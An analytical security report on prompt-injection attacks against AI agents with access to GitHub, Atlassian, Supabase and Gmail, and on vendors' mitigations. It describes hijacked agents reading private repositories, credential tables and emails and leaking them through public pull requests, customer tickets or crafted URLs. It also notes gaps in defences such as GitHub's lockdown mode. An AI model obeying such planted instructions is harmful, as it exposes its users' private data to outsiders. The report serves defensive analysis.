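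Separate sessions achieve a similar result without needing a history. Each session has its own token and starts with an empty context, so no single run contains both r and w. The argument still holds because no token serves both tasks.

### Invariant's rule of one repository per session

Invariant Labs published its own version as a short policy for its Guardrails product. The policy looks for two calls in the same session, both on a list of repository tools, and raises a violation if they name a different repository or a different owner:

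block(cⱼ) if repository(cᵢ) ≠ repository(cⱼ) for some earlier call cᵢ

In the May run, the agent would have begun with the issues in pacman. When it tried to read a file in a private repository, the policy would have compared the two repositories' names and blocked the call. Because the policy blocks the read instead of waiting for a public write, the file's contents never enter the model's context and cannot leave through any other tool. The policy doesn't have to recognize hostile text, so an attacker can't evade it by rewording the issue.

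For a session that begins in pacman, the effect resembles that of a pacman-only token. The difference is that the user can keep one broad token instead of creating or changing one for each project, because each session is limited to the first repository the agent opens. A developer can still work on a private library in one session and a public tool in the next.

The rule as published may leave a gap. A call that looks up a user's repositories doesn't have to name a particular one, so the policy might have nothing to compare. The agent could then learn the names of private repositories, which were part of what leaked in May, and write them into pacman's pull request. Whether this works depends on which tools are on the list and how the policy treats a call without a repository name.

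The rule also covers only repository tools, so it misses private data that the agent reads from a mailbox, and it does not prevent harmful changes within a single repository.

Invariant says that its approach maintains "full functionality within authorized boundaries". This is true for a task that stays in one repository, but the rule would block an agent from comparing two projects, updating a shared dependency across ten of them, or fixing a public tool that relies on private code. It applies to public and private repositories alike, so it also stops the agent from moving between two public ones.

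### The cost of least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. Invariant recommends it before anything else, but adds that token permissions often impose "rigid constraints" that limit what an agent can do. GitHub's own documents support Invariant's point about these constraints.

Narrowing a token takes effort. GitHub's *Template URLs for fine-grained PATs and updated permissions UI* (2025) reports that developers found it hard to know whether they had chosen the right permissions because there were so many. In August 2025, GitHub responded with links that fill in the token form in advance. Its link for updating code and opening pull requests also includes permission to edit workflow files, which define jobs that GitHub runs automatically. A note tells users to remove this permission if they don't need it. Haulos considers control over those jobs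 a way out of an agent's sandbox, because the jobs run elsewhere with network access. A user who keeps the link's default permissions may therefore give an agent more access than its task requires.

One Hacker News commenter said they could easily imagine a user seeing the twenty or thirty permissions, giving up, and creating a classic token with access to everything and no expiry date. Another said they had done this.

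Some tasks are impossible with a fine-grained token. GitHub's list of gaps includes contributing to public repositories where the user is not a member, working on an organization's repository as an outside collaborator, and accessing several organizations at once. GitHub promises to close these gaps, but for now someone who fixes bugs in other people's open-source projects, a common use for a coding agent, has to use a classic token.

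Managing many narrow tokens is also a burden. GitHub allows a user fifty fine-grained tokens, so a developer with sixty projects could not have one for each. GitHub's *Compromised runners*, which covers automated jobs, warns users never to use a classic token. It describes a safer arrangement, a fine-grained token on a separate account with access only to the repositories the job needs, but says this does not scale.

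Even with a perfect form, the user sets the permissions before the work begins, and an agent may discover halfway through a repair that the fault is in another repository. If the token doesn't cover that repository, the agent has to stop and ask. If the user included it just in case, the token is broader than most of the agent's tasks need.

### Misconfiguration or architectural fault

To decide between the two verdicts, it helps to ask whether any token would permit everything the user wants done and still block the attack. If one would, the user or whoever set up the agent chose the wrong token. Otherwise, no choice of token would have been right.

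In Invariant's demonstration, the user asked for work on pacman's issues, and a token for pacman alone would have allowed all of it. GitHub had offered such fine-grained tokens since October 2022, and GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025) announced their full release on 18 March, about ten weeks before Invariant published. On these facts, the May leak was a misconfiguration. Invariant's claim that the vulnerability affects any agent using the server is too broad, because an agent with the pacman token could not have fetched the private files.

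The people who call it a misconfiguration assume that the user knows which repository the agent will need. Beurer-Kellner's point about general agents concerns a different user, who gives an agent one token for both private and public projects. The two tasks need r and w, so a token that allows both tasks also allows the leak. To use a narrower token, this user would have to give up one of the tasks or separate them. That may be good advice, but giving it means accepting Invariant's point that the fault lies in how the agent combines its permissions.

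Separating the tasks often takes little effort, and many users who think they need a general agent could work with one session and one token per project. The view that the problem is architectural is strongest where a single task needs both public and private repositories, as when a public bug can only be explained by reading private code. It is also right about harm within pacman, where the agent needs permission to change the code and an attacker can misuse that permission. The same dispute returned in July 2026 over GitLost, a leak through an agent whose GitHub connection was read-only.

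## Customer tickets that turned internal permissions against their owners: Atlassian and Supabase

A token limited to pacman would have prevented the May leak because pacman contained no secrets. A support desk rarely has that advantage, because staff with access to internal records read customers' tickets and reply in threads the customers can see. In the summer of 2025, researchers published two demonstrations in which an AI agent worked on the staff side of a support desk.

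### A ticket to an Atlassian service desk

Atlassian sells Jira, which companies use to track work, and Jira Service Management, which adds a portal where outsiders can file requests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* (2025), Atlassian launched an MCP server in May 2025. The server connects AI agents to these products and to Confluence, where companies keep internal documents.

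On 19 June 2025, three researchers at the network-security company Cato Networks published a proof-of-concept attack on Atlassian's MCP server (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol*). They play an outsider who files a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. When a support engineer handles the ticket with an AI assistant connected to the server, the assistant follows the instructions and fetches internal data that no customer should see. It writes the data into the same ticket, where the outsider can read it without ever contacting the MCP server.

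The researchers do not name the type of credential, but they say the agent acts with the permissions of the internal user who started it, whether that user is a person, a bot or an automated integration. In effect, the credential let the agent read and write whatever the engineer could in the company's Atlassian account, and the ticket was the exfiltration channel.

Willison's *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol* quotes Atlassian's description of the server, which promises multi-step actions that keep data secure and within permissions. In Cato's demonstration, the agent did stay within the support engineer's permissions, since support engineers may read internal records and answering tickets is their job. The outsider still received data they had no permission to see.

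Cato's researchers include no response from Atlassian and don't say whether they contacted the company before publishing. They present the risk as a pattern that any vendor's product could share. They published a video of the attack but don't say how many attempts it took or exactly which records leaked. Their conclusion that an attacker can gain "privileged access without ever authenticating" is a little strong, because the attacker gets only what the agent writes into the ticket, not an account or lasting access.

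Waizel and colleagues also describe a second scenario, which they did not demonstrate. An attacker takes over a partner company's email account and files a feature request. When a product manager uses an agent to answer it, the agent also comments on every open Jira issue with a link to a page the attacker controls. A colleague trusts the link because it appears in an internal issue, and the page installs malware. The agent reads nothing confidential, so Willison's three conditions for data theft do not cover the case. The agent needs only permission to comment, which many support tasks require.

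The researchers suggest defending against this with a rule in Cato's own product that either blocks MCP tools for creating, adding or editing content, or raises an alert when an agent uses one. Blocking would have kept the internal data out of the ticket, but it would also have stopped automatic replies, which the researchers list among the server's uses. An alert allows the replies, but someone then has to read each one and notice any information the customer shouldn't see.

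### A support message and a developer's database

Supabase hosts Postgres databases for application developers. Each application normally has its own project, which contains a database and related services. Supabase's MCP server lets a coding agent query these databases in SQL.

General Analysis, an AI-security company, tested this server with an invented support-ticket application. Willison (2025) quotes its account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. In the test, a developer asks the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets. One customer's message contains instructions for the agent. The agent follows them, reading the private table integration_tokens and inserting its contents as a new message in that customer's ticket thread.

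The table's name suggests that it held credentials for other services. If so, the attacker could use the stolen tokens without any further help from the agent. Short token lifetimes and proof of possession could limit the damage after the theft.

*When AI Has Root*, a post by Pomerium, which sells access controls for agents, describes three kinds of user in the application. Customers could see only what the database's rules allowed them. Human support staff had no rights to the sensitive tables. The developer's agent worked as service_role, a database role with far wider powers. An agent with a support worker's rights could not have read the private table, so the attack worked only because someone with more access opened the ticket.

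This set-up had two layers of authority. The agent's MCP server first needed a credential for Supabase itself, and *Supabase MCP*, an earlier set of instructions, shows the server starting with a personal access token. Supabase (2026) later acknowledged that such a token could do anything the user's account could do, in every organization and project. So in 2025 a developer could not create a narrower token and could only restrict the server, using optional settings for a single project and for read-only use.

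The second layer was the database role under which the agent's SQL ran. Supabase disagreed with General Analysis about how to describe that role's powers.

### Row-level security and the service role

Row-level security is a Postgres feature that limits which rows of a table a database role may read or change. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that Postgres checks grants to determine whether a role may perform an operation on the table at all, and policies to determine which rows the operation applies to. In a ticket system, a policy might let customers read only the tickets they filed.

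Some roles are exempt from the policies. For a table with row-level security turned on, the whole check is roughly:

permitted(role, operation, row) = grant(role, operation, table) and (exempt(role) or policy(role, operation, row))

The April 2025 version of Supabase's *Row Level Security* lists both the service_role and postgres roles as able to bypass the policies. General Analysis said the agent's queries ran as service_role. The result would have been the same if they had run as postgres.

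Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it says remains "fully enforced", but concedes that a server may operate with higher privilege and that this one did. These statements are compatible because Postgres applied its rules correctly, and one of those rules exempts service_role from the policies. The policies still limited customers who queried the database directly to their own rows, but they did not restrict the agent.

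The credential was therefore over-privileged. Listing tickets requires permission to read only one or two tables, but this agent could read and change every row in the database.

But the agent had no more power than the developer, who administered the project and could have run the same two queries by hand. Supabase warns in its documentation that the server operates with the developer's permissions, so developers should not give it to their customers. In Cato's case, too, the agent had exactly the access of the person who started it. The two users differed in how much of their access was unrelated to answering a ticket.

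| | Atlassian (Cato Networks) | Supabase (General Analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Not named in Cato's report | Personal access token for the MCP server, with queries running as service_role |
| Scope | Whatever the engineer could read and write | Every project in the account by default, and every row in the database |
| Whose authority | A support engineer's | A developer's |
| Access the task did not need | Internal records unrelated to the ticket | Private tables, and permission to write |
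| Exfiltration channel | The customer's ticket | The customer's ticket thread |
| Vendor's response | None in Cato's report | Warnings, new settings and, later, scoped tokens |

### Supabase's response

When Willison wrote about the attack in July 2025, he credited Supabase for already recommending a read-only, single-project configuration. He pointed out that a read-only server removes the agent's means of sending data to the attacker, because in this attack the agent sent it by writing to the database. But he wanted Supabase to be much more explicit about prompt injection, and considered even read-only access to a database an enormous risk.

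Supabase published a fuller answer in September. Its author admits to having first wanted to dispute how General Analysis had set up the server, but then accepted that many people who build applications with AI work alone and develop directly on the live database, without a separate copy for testing. According to the post, no Supabase customer had reported a leak through MCP.

By then the company had tried to protect the model by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow instructions found in the data. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. Supabase reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main recommendation is never to connect an agent to a live application's real data, and to use a development copy or anonymized records instead.

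Since then, Supabase has added a hosted server that users log in to through OAuth. Supabase's instructions, published with the server's code, recommend the read-only and single-project settings, and the URL that users copy from the Supabase dashboard already includes both. If a user leaves them out, the server can access and write to all the organization's projects.

Read-only mode has also become stricter. It used to cover only the two tools that run SQL, so an agent could still create projects. It now disables every tool that makes changes, including the one that deploys edge functions, which are small programs that run on Supabase's servers and that an attacker might have used to send data out.

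OAuth offers less control than these settings. If an AI application cannot register itself automatically, the user has to create an OAuth app by hand. Supabase tells users to grant that app write access to all available scopes because the server does not yet support finer ones, so a user who follows the instructions approves far more access than a read-only session needs.

On 10 August 2026, Supabase began offering a small group of users personal access tokens limited to chosen projects and permissions, but warned that these did not yet work with its MCP server. They now appear to, since Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission that each MCP tool requires. With such a token, an agent can query one project's database but cannot deploy code or reach any other project.

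The tool that runs SQL is the most important entry in that list for the General Analysis attack. It requires only read permission for the database, but that permission can't be limited to particular tables or rows. A token that lets the agent list tickets therefore also lets it query the table of credentials.

It is less clear whether that token would block the second step, the message to the attacker. Supabase's documentation lists "Run a query" under both read-only and read-and-write access, but Supabase doesn't explain whether read-only access blocks queries that change data. Until Supabase clarifies this, the server's read-only setting is the safer choice, since it runs every query as a read-only database user. Supabase's developer reference doesn't specify whether row-level policies apply to that user, so a read-only agent may still see every customer's rows.

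Supabase also recommends approving each tool call by hand and checking that the whole call is visible on screen. Manual approval has a weakness with SQL because a single tool runs every query. A developer who chooses "always allow" after seeing a harmless list of tickets has also approved queries that read the credentials and write to the customer.

### When one project contains all three conditions

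Willison observes that most attacks of this kind depend on a user combining several MCP servers, but that Supabase's server, like GitHub's, can meet all three conditions alone. General Analysis's example goes further than GitHub's because the hostile message, the table of credentials and the reply thread were all in one project.

Write R(x) for the data that x can read and W(x) for the places where x can write. An outsider can steal data through a hijacked agent when both of these are true:

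1. R(agent) contains something that R(outsider) does not.
2. W(agent) contains a place that is also in R(outsider).

If the agent is limited to project P, it can read only R(agent) ∩ P and write only to W(agent) ∩ P. In the GitHub case, P was the pacman repository, and the limit made the first condition false because every private file was outside P. In the Supabase case, both conditions remain true because P contains both the credentials and the ticket thread.

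A project limit is still worth having. It would keep an agent that reads a ticket for one application out of the other applications' databases, but it would not protect the project that the ticket belongs to.

Read-only mode removes the second condition within Supabase. In General Analysis's demonstration, the developer asked only for a list of tickets, so this setting, which already existed, would have stopped the leak without interfering with the task. However, an agent in a code editor may have other ways to send data out, such as a terminal or a web tool, which the database setting does not control. A read-only agent also cannot post replies to customers.

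Suppose a company wants its agent to post replies and gives it a database role with a support worker's rights instead of service_role. The agent can no longer read the credentials table. But support workers normally need to see tickets from many customers, so an attacker's message could still lead the agent to copy another customer's ticket into the attacker's thread. Correcting the over-privileged role would put less data at risk but leave Supabase's users in much the same position as Cato's support engineer.

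Row-level security could protect more if the agent worked with the rights of the customer who filed the ticket. R(agent) would then contain nothing that the outsider could not already read, and the first condition would be false. Similarly, Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to write the debugging file with the authority of the user who had named it. Supabase offers a second MCP server for connecting an application's own users, and says this approach uses the application's existing permissions and row-level policies.

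That arrangement suits an agent that tells customers about their own orders. It is less useful for a support engineer who wants the agent to consult internal notes or look for similar complaints, because the customer isn't allowed to see either. It also requires a separate session for each customer. A developer who asks for the latest tickets brings messages from many customers into one context, and no single customer's permissions cover that request.

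Supabase's advice to keep agents away from real data also makes the first condition false, since a test database contains nothing worth stealing. Developers can often follow this advice, but a support team cannot because it has to work on real tickets. The team could let the agent read internal records and draft an answer, and have the engineer send it. The agent would have no permission to write where the customer can read, and the engineer would have only one short text to check for other people's data.

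## A mailbox grant that the task really needed: the ShadowLeak case

An assistant that only reads its user's mail to summarize it can still be used to steal that mail, though it seems safer than one that answers customers. In September 2025 the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack on one such assistant, OpenAI's Deep Research. The attacker's only contact with the victim was an email. The hijacked agent needed only the access that the user's own request required to steal from the mailbox.

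### The request and the leak

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in February 2025. A user gives it a subject, and it reads sources for five to thirty minutes before writing a report. It can search the web, and users can connect it to services such as Gmail. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, by Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly, assumes a user who has turned on both web search and Gmail.

This user asks the agent to research the day's emails and check every source that might help with a question about new employees. The inbox contains a genuine message from the human resources department with an employee's name and address, and the attacker's email, which looks like a routine note about a company restructuring. The attacker can use email formatting to hide instructions that a model will read but a person won't notice. In them, the attacker asks the agent to take the personal details from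 the human resources message and look them up on the attacker's website, which the email presents as a company service.

The agent read both messages through the Gmail connection. It then used its browsing tool to request a page from the attacker's server, putting the employee's details in the address. Web servers commonly log requested addresses, so the attacker only had to read the log. ChatGPT displayed nothing about the request and did not ask the user to confirm it.

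The agent refused the researchers' first, blunt attempts, and at one point it searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers kept revising the email until, they report, it worked every time in repeated tests, though they don't say how many tests they ran. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces much of the same email and puts its success rate at 50%. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a separate advisory for companies, gives a rate of roughly half for a simple version and considerably higher for an improved one, so OpenAI and Radware may have tested different versions.

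### The narrowest scope that allows the task

Radware does not name the Gmail scope that the connection held in 2025. A 2026 OpenAI help article lists the connection's scope as gmail.modify. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) says this scope covers reading, composing and sending mail. If the connection already had that scope in 2025, it was broader than a summary requires, and a hijacked agent might have been able to send mail under the user's name. But ShadowLeak sent no mail from the victim's account, so a read-only connection would have leaked the same data.

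The gmail.readonly scope lets an application view the user's messages and settings. Google offers a few narrower scopes, but none fits the request. The gmail.metadata scope gives access to labels and headers, such as the sender and subject, but not message bodies. It would have kept the agent from reading the employee's address, but also nearly everything the user wanted it to read. Another group of scopes applies only while the user is running an add-on, a small program inside Gmail. The names of these scopes refer to the "current message", which suits help with one open email but not research across an inbox. Google has no scope that limits reading by label, date or sender. According to Google Cloud's documentation, Google's own connector for AI agents also requests gmail.readonly to search and read mail.

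A perfectly scoped token would not have helped either, because it would still have to cover every message the agent needed to read to do what the user asked. In Radware's example, the agent needed to read the attacker's email, because it arrived among the day's messages, and the human resources message, because it concerned new employees.

This makes ShadowLeak harder to prevent with scopes than the earlier cases. Working on pacman's issues did not require access to the user's private repositories, and listing Supabase tickets did not require access to the table of credentials, so both agents had access they should not have had. In ShadowLeak, the stolen details were in a message that the user had, in effect, asked the agent to read.

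### Who could see the two halves

To cause harm, the attack had to read the mailbox and send the data out. Gmail authorized the read because the token was valid and covered the mailbox. The data then went from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's server without passing through Gmail. The attacker's server required no token, so no check like the `allow` function took place for that request.

In the GitHub case, the last call went to GitHub, which would have refused it if the token had lacked write permission. The ShadowLeak request went to the attacker's server, which would not refuse it. The earlier remedy for sequences was to remove one of two permissions, but here only reading the mailbox required a permission, and the task depended on it.

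Google could see some of what happened. It received the attacker's email and could have examined the formatting. It could also have recorded that OpenAI's application fetched two messages with a valid token, but the agent would have fetched the same two if the attacker's email had been harmless. Google could not see the request to the attacker's server or what the agent did with the text after reading it.

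Google's best opportunity to stop the attack was therefore when the email arrived. Radware advises companies to strip invisible text from messages before an agent reads them, but expects this to be far less effective against an agent that an attacker has manipulated into acting as an insider. OpenAI says that filters that try to recognize injections usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognizing one is like recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context.

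The user's employer could see even less, because the request did not pass through its network or computers. According to Radware, the employer therefore had no evidence to examine afterwards. Only OpenAI handled both the mailbox contents and the outgoing request, so only OpenAI could have connected them.

Radware recommends giving agents separate scopes and separate accounts for reading and acting. That would have changed little here, since opening a web page requires no account. Turning off web access while Gmail was connected would have stopped this leak. The user could not then have combined mail with outside sources, which is much of the reason for using Deep Research. But summarizing the day's mail doesn't require the web.

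Radware also proposes software that compares an agent's actions with the user's goals, and it was recruiting testers for its own product. Such a check might have detected an unfamiliar website. But the attacker had presented the lookup as part of a task about employees, so a check that judges actions by their apparent purpose could have made the same mistake as the agent.

### Letting the agent read less

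Even without a suitable Google scope, a program between the agent and Gmail could hold the broad token and pass on only some of the messages. If G is the set of messages it passes on, a theft like ShadowLeak requires two things:

attacker's email ∈ G and secret message ∈ G

A limit that keeps the attacker's email out of G stops the attack, while one that keeps out most of the secret messages only reduces what the attacker can take. The table applies some possible limits to Radware's example.

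| The agent may read | Would this have stopped ShadowLeak? | What it would have protected | What the user would have lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with one label, such as "HR" | Only if the attacker's email did not receive the label | All mail without the label | Relevant messages that nobody had labelled |
| Today's messages | No, if the secret message also arrived today | All older mail | Earlier messages that explain today's |
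| Messages from the human resources address | Yes, unless that department forwarded or quoted the attacker's text | Mail from everyone else | Answers from managers, the new employee or outside suppliers |
| At most twenty messages per session | No, because the theft needs only two | Everything beyond the twenty | A complete answer on a busy day |

The sender limit is the most useful for this request because it removes the untrusted content, one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. It suits a general summary poorly, since people also want to hear about mail from customers and strangers. Allowing every sender inside the user's organization would be a compromise, but would still leave out most of what a salesperson needs to read.

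A label works well if the user applies it by hand. Many people would use an automatic filter instead, and a filter that looks for words about hiring would probably label the attacker's email too. The agent must also be unable to change labels. Google Cloud's connector has tools for adding and removing them, and a hijacked agent with those tools could give itself access to more messages by labeling them.

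The date limit would have done little for the employee in Radware's example, but it could greatly reduce the loss in a worse attack. If a mailbox has received 20,000 messages over five years, or about eleven a day, an agent limited to one day's mail exposes about one message in 1,800. This protects old contracts and medical letters, but an attacker who sends a fresh email every day to someone who asks for a summary every day could eventually collect all the new mail.

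OpenAI similarly argues for limits by comparing an agent to an employee who can give customers refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the employee, so its systems cap the refund. A limit on the mail an agent can read works the same way, but it is harder to set because one message can be worth far more to a thief than many others. Radware mentions, for example, passwords and access tokens that staff have left in email threads.

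Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a January 2026 attack on another mail assistant, Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injected email caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's online form. A limit of five messages per request would not have prevented the theft, but it would have kept most of those messages private.

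OpenAI now has limits of this kind for some other data. According to a later version of its help article, administrators of Enterprise workspaces with these controls can block the agent from searching, reading or writing to entire shared drives in Google Drive. For Gmail, OpenAI describes sender and subject conditions on tasks that start when a new message arrives, but it does not say that these conditions restrict what the agent may read once the task has started.

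Notebookcheck reports that since 28 August 2026, users have been able to connect several Google accounts to ChatGPT and search them in one conversation. An email to someone's personal address might therefore reach an agent that can also read their work mail.

### The fix, and the attack that got past it

Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged the problem and marked it resolved on 3 September. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, Radware had seen no sign that anyone had used the attack against real victims. Radware confirmed to SecurityWeek that the attack no longer worked, but said a fairly large threat surface remained.

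The protections OpenAI has described since then limit how the agent can send data out. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, Babo explains that OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, so the agent could open a link only exactly as received. He found a way to leak Gmail data without altering any link, and reported it on 26 September 2025, just over three weeks after OpenAI had marked ShadowLeak as resolved. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January.

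Babo also showed that instructions in a shared file could enter ChatGPT's memory, which carries information between chats, and cause leaks in later chats. A limit on how much the agent can read per session would be much weaker against this attack, because the attacker can collect data over many sessions.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) set out a stricter rule. An agent may open an address automatically only if an independent index of the public web, built without access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. Such an address is unlikely to contain one user's private data. Otherwise OpenAI tells the agent to look elsewhere or asks the user whether to open the address. By March 2026 OpenAI was applying its link protection to searches and page visits in Deep Research. When the system detects that information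 from the conversation would go to a third party, it blocks the request or shows the user what would be sent.

OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents quiet leaks through the web address itself. The agent may still follow a stranger's instructions and write a misleading report. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, also warns that small leaks may remain possible and that some of OpenAI's own developers may not know to apply the rule.

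OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for people at higher risk. It limits outgoing requests further and became available to personal accounts in June 2026. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, approved of it because its limits do not depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security said the mode involves some loss of functionality and is not meant for everyone.

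Other assistants have also leaked data through outgoing requests. In July 2026, Willison described an attack that Ayush Paul had used to make Claude reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the links it opened, although Anthropic had designed the tool to prevent such leaks. Anthropic has since closed the gap. In a May 2026 case, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to its user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such an email, images in it could leak data, including links for downloading the user's files. A scope that allowed the agent to send mail only to its own user would still have permitted this leak.

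## How GitHub changed its MCP server afterwards

OpenAI could respond to ShadowLeak by restricting where its agent sends data, because OpenAI runs the agent. GitHub runs only the server that other companies' agents call, and Invariant had argued that no patch to that server could solve the problem. GitHub still added several controls to the server. It cited prompt injection as a reason in both its August and December 2025 announcements, but mentioned Invariant's report in neither.

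Some of these controls remove tools from the agent, which limits what it can do with its token. Others filter what the agent reads, and one filters what it writes. The table shows how each control would affect the May attack, again assuming that the agent fully obeys the planted issue.

| Control | Effect | What the server checks | Would it have stopped the May leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Takes tools away | Whether the tool can change anything | Yes within GitHub, though private files still reach the model |
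| Toolsets and single-tool selection | Takes tools away | Whether the user enabled the tool | Only with a selection too small for fixing code |
| Content sanitization (December 2025) | Filters reading | Whether text contains hidden characters or markup | No, because the issue was visible prose |
| Lockdown mode (December 2025) | Filters reading | Whether the author may change the public repository | Yes if the agent opens the issue by itself, but probably not if it lists issues |
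| Push protection (August 2025) | Filters writing | Whether text looks like a credential | No, because a salary is not a credential |

### Taking tools away

Read-only mode and toolsets already existed when GitHub published its December changelog. In read-only mode, the server offers only tools that cannot change anything. According to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, this setting overrides all others, so write tools are unavailable even if a user requests them by name.

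In May, read-only mode would have let the agent read the planted issue and the private files, but given it no tool for creating a branch or opening a pull request. The mode is also safer in one respect than a read-only token, which some users had found could still open issues in public repositories. It removes the tool for writing issues, so an agent that works only through the server cannot open them. However, read-only access did not prevent the GitLost leak of July 2026.

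The mode does not change the token itself. Many coding agents can also run commands on the user's machine, where GitHub recommends keeping the token in an environment variable or a protected file. An agent that found it there could send requests to GitHub directly, with every permission the token carries. In the notation used earlier, an agent that goes through the server can make a request when:

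action ∈ enabled tools and allow(token, action, resource)

Selecting tools doesn't restrict which resources those tools can reach, so it offers limited protection. The server groups related tools into toolsets, and the June 2026 instructions list twenty. If the user chooses none, the server loads five, which cover repositories, issues, pull requests, users and general context. All six calls in the May attack use tools from those five, so an installation with default settings would still permit the leak.

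Since December 2025 users have also been able to pick individual tools. GitHub promoted this mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, the text it can take in at once. Previously, someone who wanted only two popular tools, one for reading files and one for reading pull requests, had to load 27. GitHub found that loading only three to ten of the most-used tools took up roughly 60 to 90% less space than the default toolsets. Users who trim the list to save space also reduce what a hijacked agent can do.

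How much limiting the tools helps depends on the task. An agent that only answers questions in pacman's issues could manage with one tool for reading issues and one for adding comments. It could not open private files, so the salary would have stayed private if it was in a file. But both tools accept the name of any repository, so with a token for the whole account, the agent could read an issue in a private project and repeat it in a public comment. An agent that fixes code needs tools for reading files, committing changes and opening pull requests, which are enough for the whole attack. Only a narrower token limits which repositories the tools can reach.

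Users can also exclude particular tools, and GitHub's guide gives the example of removing the ones that create and merge pull requests. This only partly addresses the problem Formal found, that write permission for files also covers merging, because the default repository toolset includes a tool that commits files to any branch the agent names. Unless the repository has rules protecting its main branch, a hijacked agent could still change the published code there without merging anything.

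These settings can separate reading from writing, which GitHub's broader credentials cannot. GitHub lists the same "repo" scope as the requirement for reading a file and for changing one, so a user with a classic token or an OAuth grant can allow reading alone only through the server's settings. When a tool needs an OAuth scope that the user hasn't granted, GitHub's hosted server prompts them to authorize it, but a user who approves "repo" so that the agent can read one private file has also authorized it to commit changes.

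### Removing hidden text

By default, GitHub's server now removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML, and text hidden by code block formatting from issues and pull requests before passing them to the model. In the December changelog's example, a code block displays one harmless line but also contains a hidden request for a list of the user's private repositories. The model receives only the harmless line.

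Sanitization would have left Invariant's issue unchanged, since the issue had no hidden text. It is more useful when a person reads an issue before giving it to an agent, because the person and the model then see nearly the same text. A maintainer who read pacman's issues first might well notice a stranger asking for a biography drawn from the author's other projects, but in the May case the user left the reading to the agent.

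### Lockdown mode and honest strangers

Lockdown mode judges text by its author, and users have to turn it on. GitHub's *lockdown* (2026), the documentation for the code behind it, gives the rule, which amounts to:

safe = private(repository) or push(author) or trusted_bot(author) or author = viewer

Here push(author) means the author currently has push access, or permission to change the repository's files. The viewer is the user whose token the agent is using. If the author of an issue or pull request fails the test, the server returns an error instead. It leaves out comments and reviews by authors who fail it but returns the rest.

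The issue planted in pacman satisfies none of the rule's four parts, so a request to open it would have returned an error. Rewording the issue would not have helped the attacker, because the rule ignores its text. Blocking the issue removes the untrusted content, one of Willison's three conditions, so the user could have kept a broad token without this particular leak.

That result depends on which tool the agent uses. GitHub says lockdown mode ensures that "only content from trusted collaborators with push access is surfaced". But its list of affected tools includes those that open a single issue or pull request and read the attached discussion, and omits those that list and search issues. GitHub's source code from early 2026 has the same gap. The function that opens one issue checks its author, but the function that lists issues requests the full text of each one without that check. Arora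 had found that the listing tool returned the planted text in the original attack. An agent asked to go through pacman's issues would probably have received that text in its first call, even with lockdown mode on. The list of affected tools was the same in version 1.4.0, released in June 2026.

A user could close the gap by excluding the listing and searching tools, but would then have to tell the agent which issues to open. Lockdown mode would also hide every outsider's honest report from the agent. Public projects depend on strangers to report faults, and pacman appears to have had a single owner, so an agent in lockdown mode would have had little to work on except the owner's notes.

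GitHub acknowledges this drawback in its documentation for Agentic Workflows, a system that runs agents automatically in a repository. The documentation lists jobs for which users can turn lockdown mode off if they have other safety controls. These include sorting incoming issues, planning work from them, and detecting spam, which an agent cannot do if the server hides the spam. Lockdown mode suits an agent that doesn't need to read strangers' text, such as one that updates a project's documentation. The user in May had asked their agent to address the issues, so it needed to read what strangers had written.

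Even when lockdown mode works as designed, it filters text by the account that posted it, not by where the text came from. If a maintainer pastes a customer's message into an issue, the server treats it as the maintainer's. The mode also accepts everything in a private repository, including text from people who can comment there but not change files. Its acceptance of the user's own posts matters most for agents, because an agent posts under its user's name. If injected text leads the agent to repeat the instructions in a comment, lockdown mode will accept that comment in the next session as the user's own. By June 2026 the server's code included a package for information-flow labels, which could in principle stay attached to text when it is copied.

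### Errors in deciding whom to trust

Lockdown mode also blocked content it should have allowed. In *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens*, the developer dsyme reported that it blocked everything in public repositories when the agent ran in an automated job. The server checked whether an author had push access by requesting the repository's list of collaborators. GitHub returns an empty list if the token lacks sufficient rights to see them, so the server treated every author as untrusted. It also recognized only one bot, Copilot, and therefore blocked text from GitHub's own automation. This didn't help attackers, but dsyme called the mode "completely unusable" for such jobs, whose owners had to either do without issue content or turn the filter off.

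Version 1.0.3 replaced the faulty logic. The security company Aikido rates the earlier error as high risk and says it could have let malicious users get past the filter, because the server might have wrongly determined an author's access or a repository's privacy. This claim is more serious than dsyme's, but Aikido gives no example of such a bypass. Its list of affected versions also starts too early, at 0.0.1, since the server had reached only 0.4.0 in May 2025, months before GitHub announced lockdown mode. The evidence for a successful bypass is therefore weak, although the code clearly produced wrong results.

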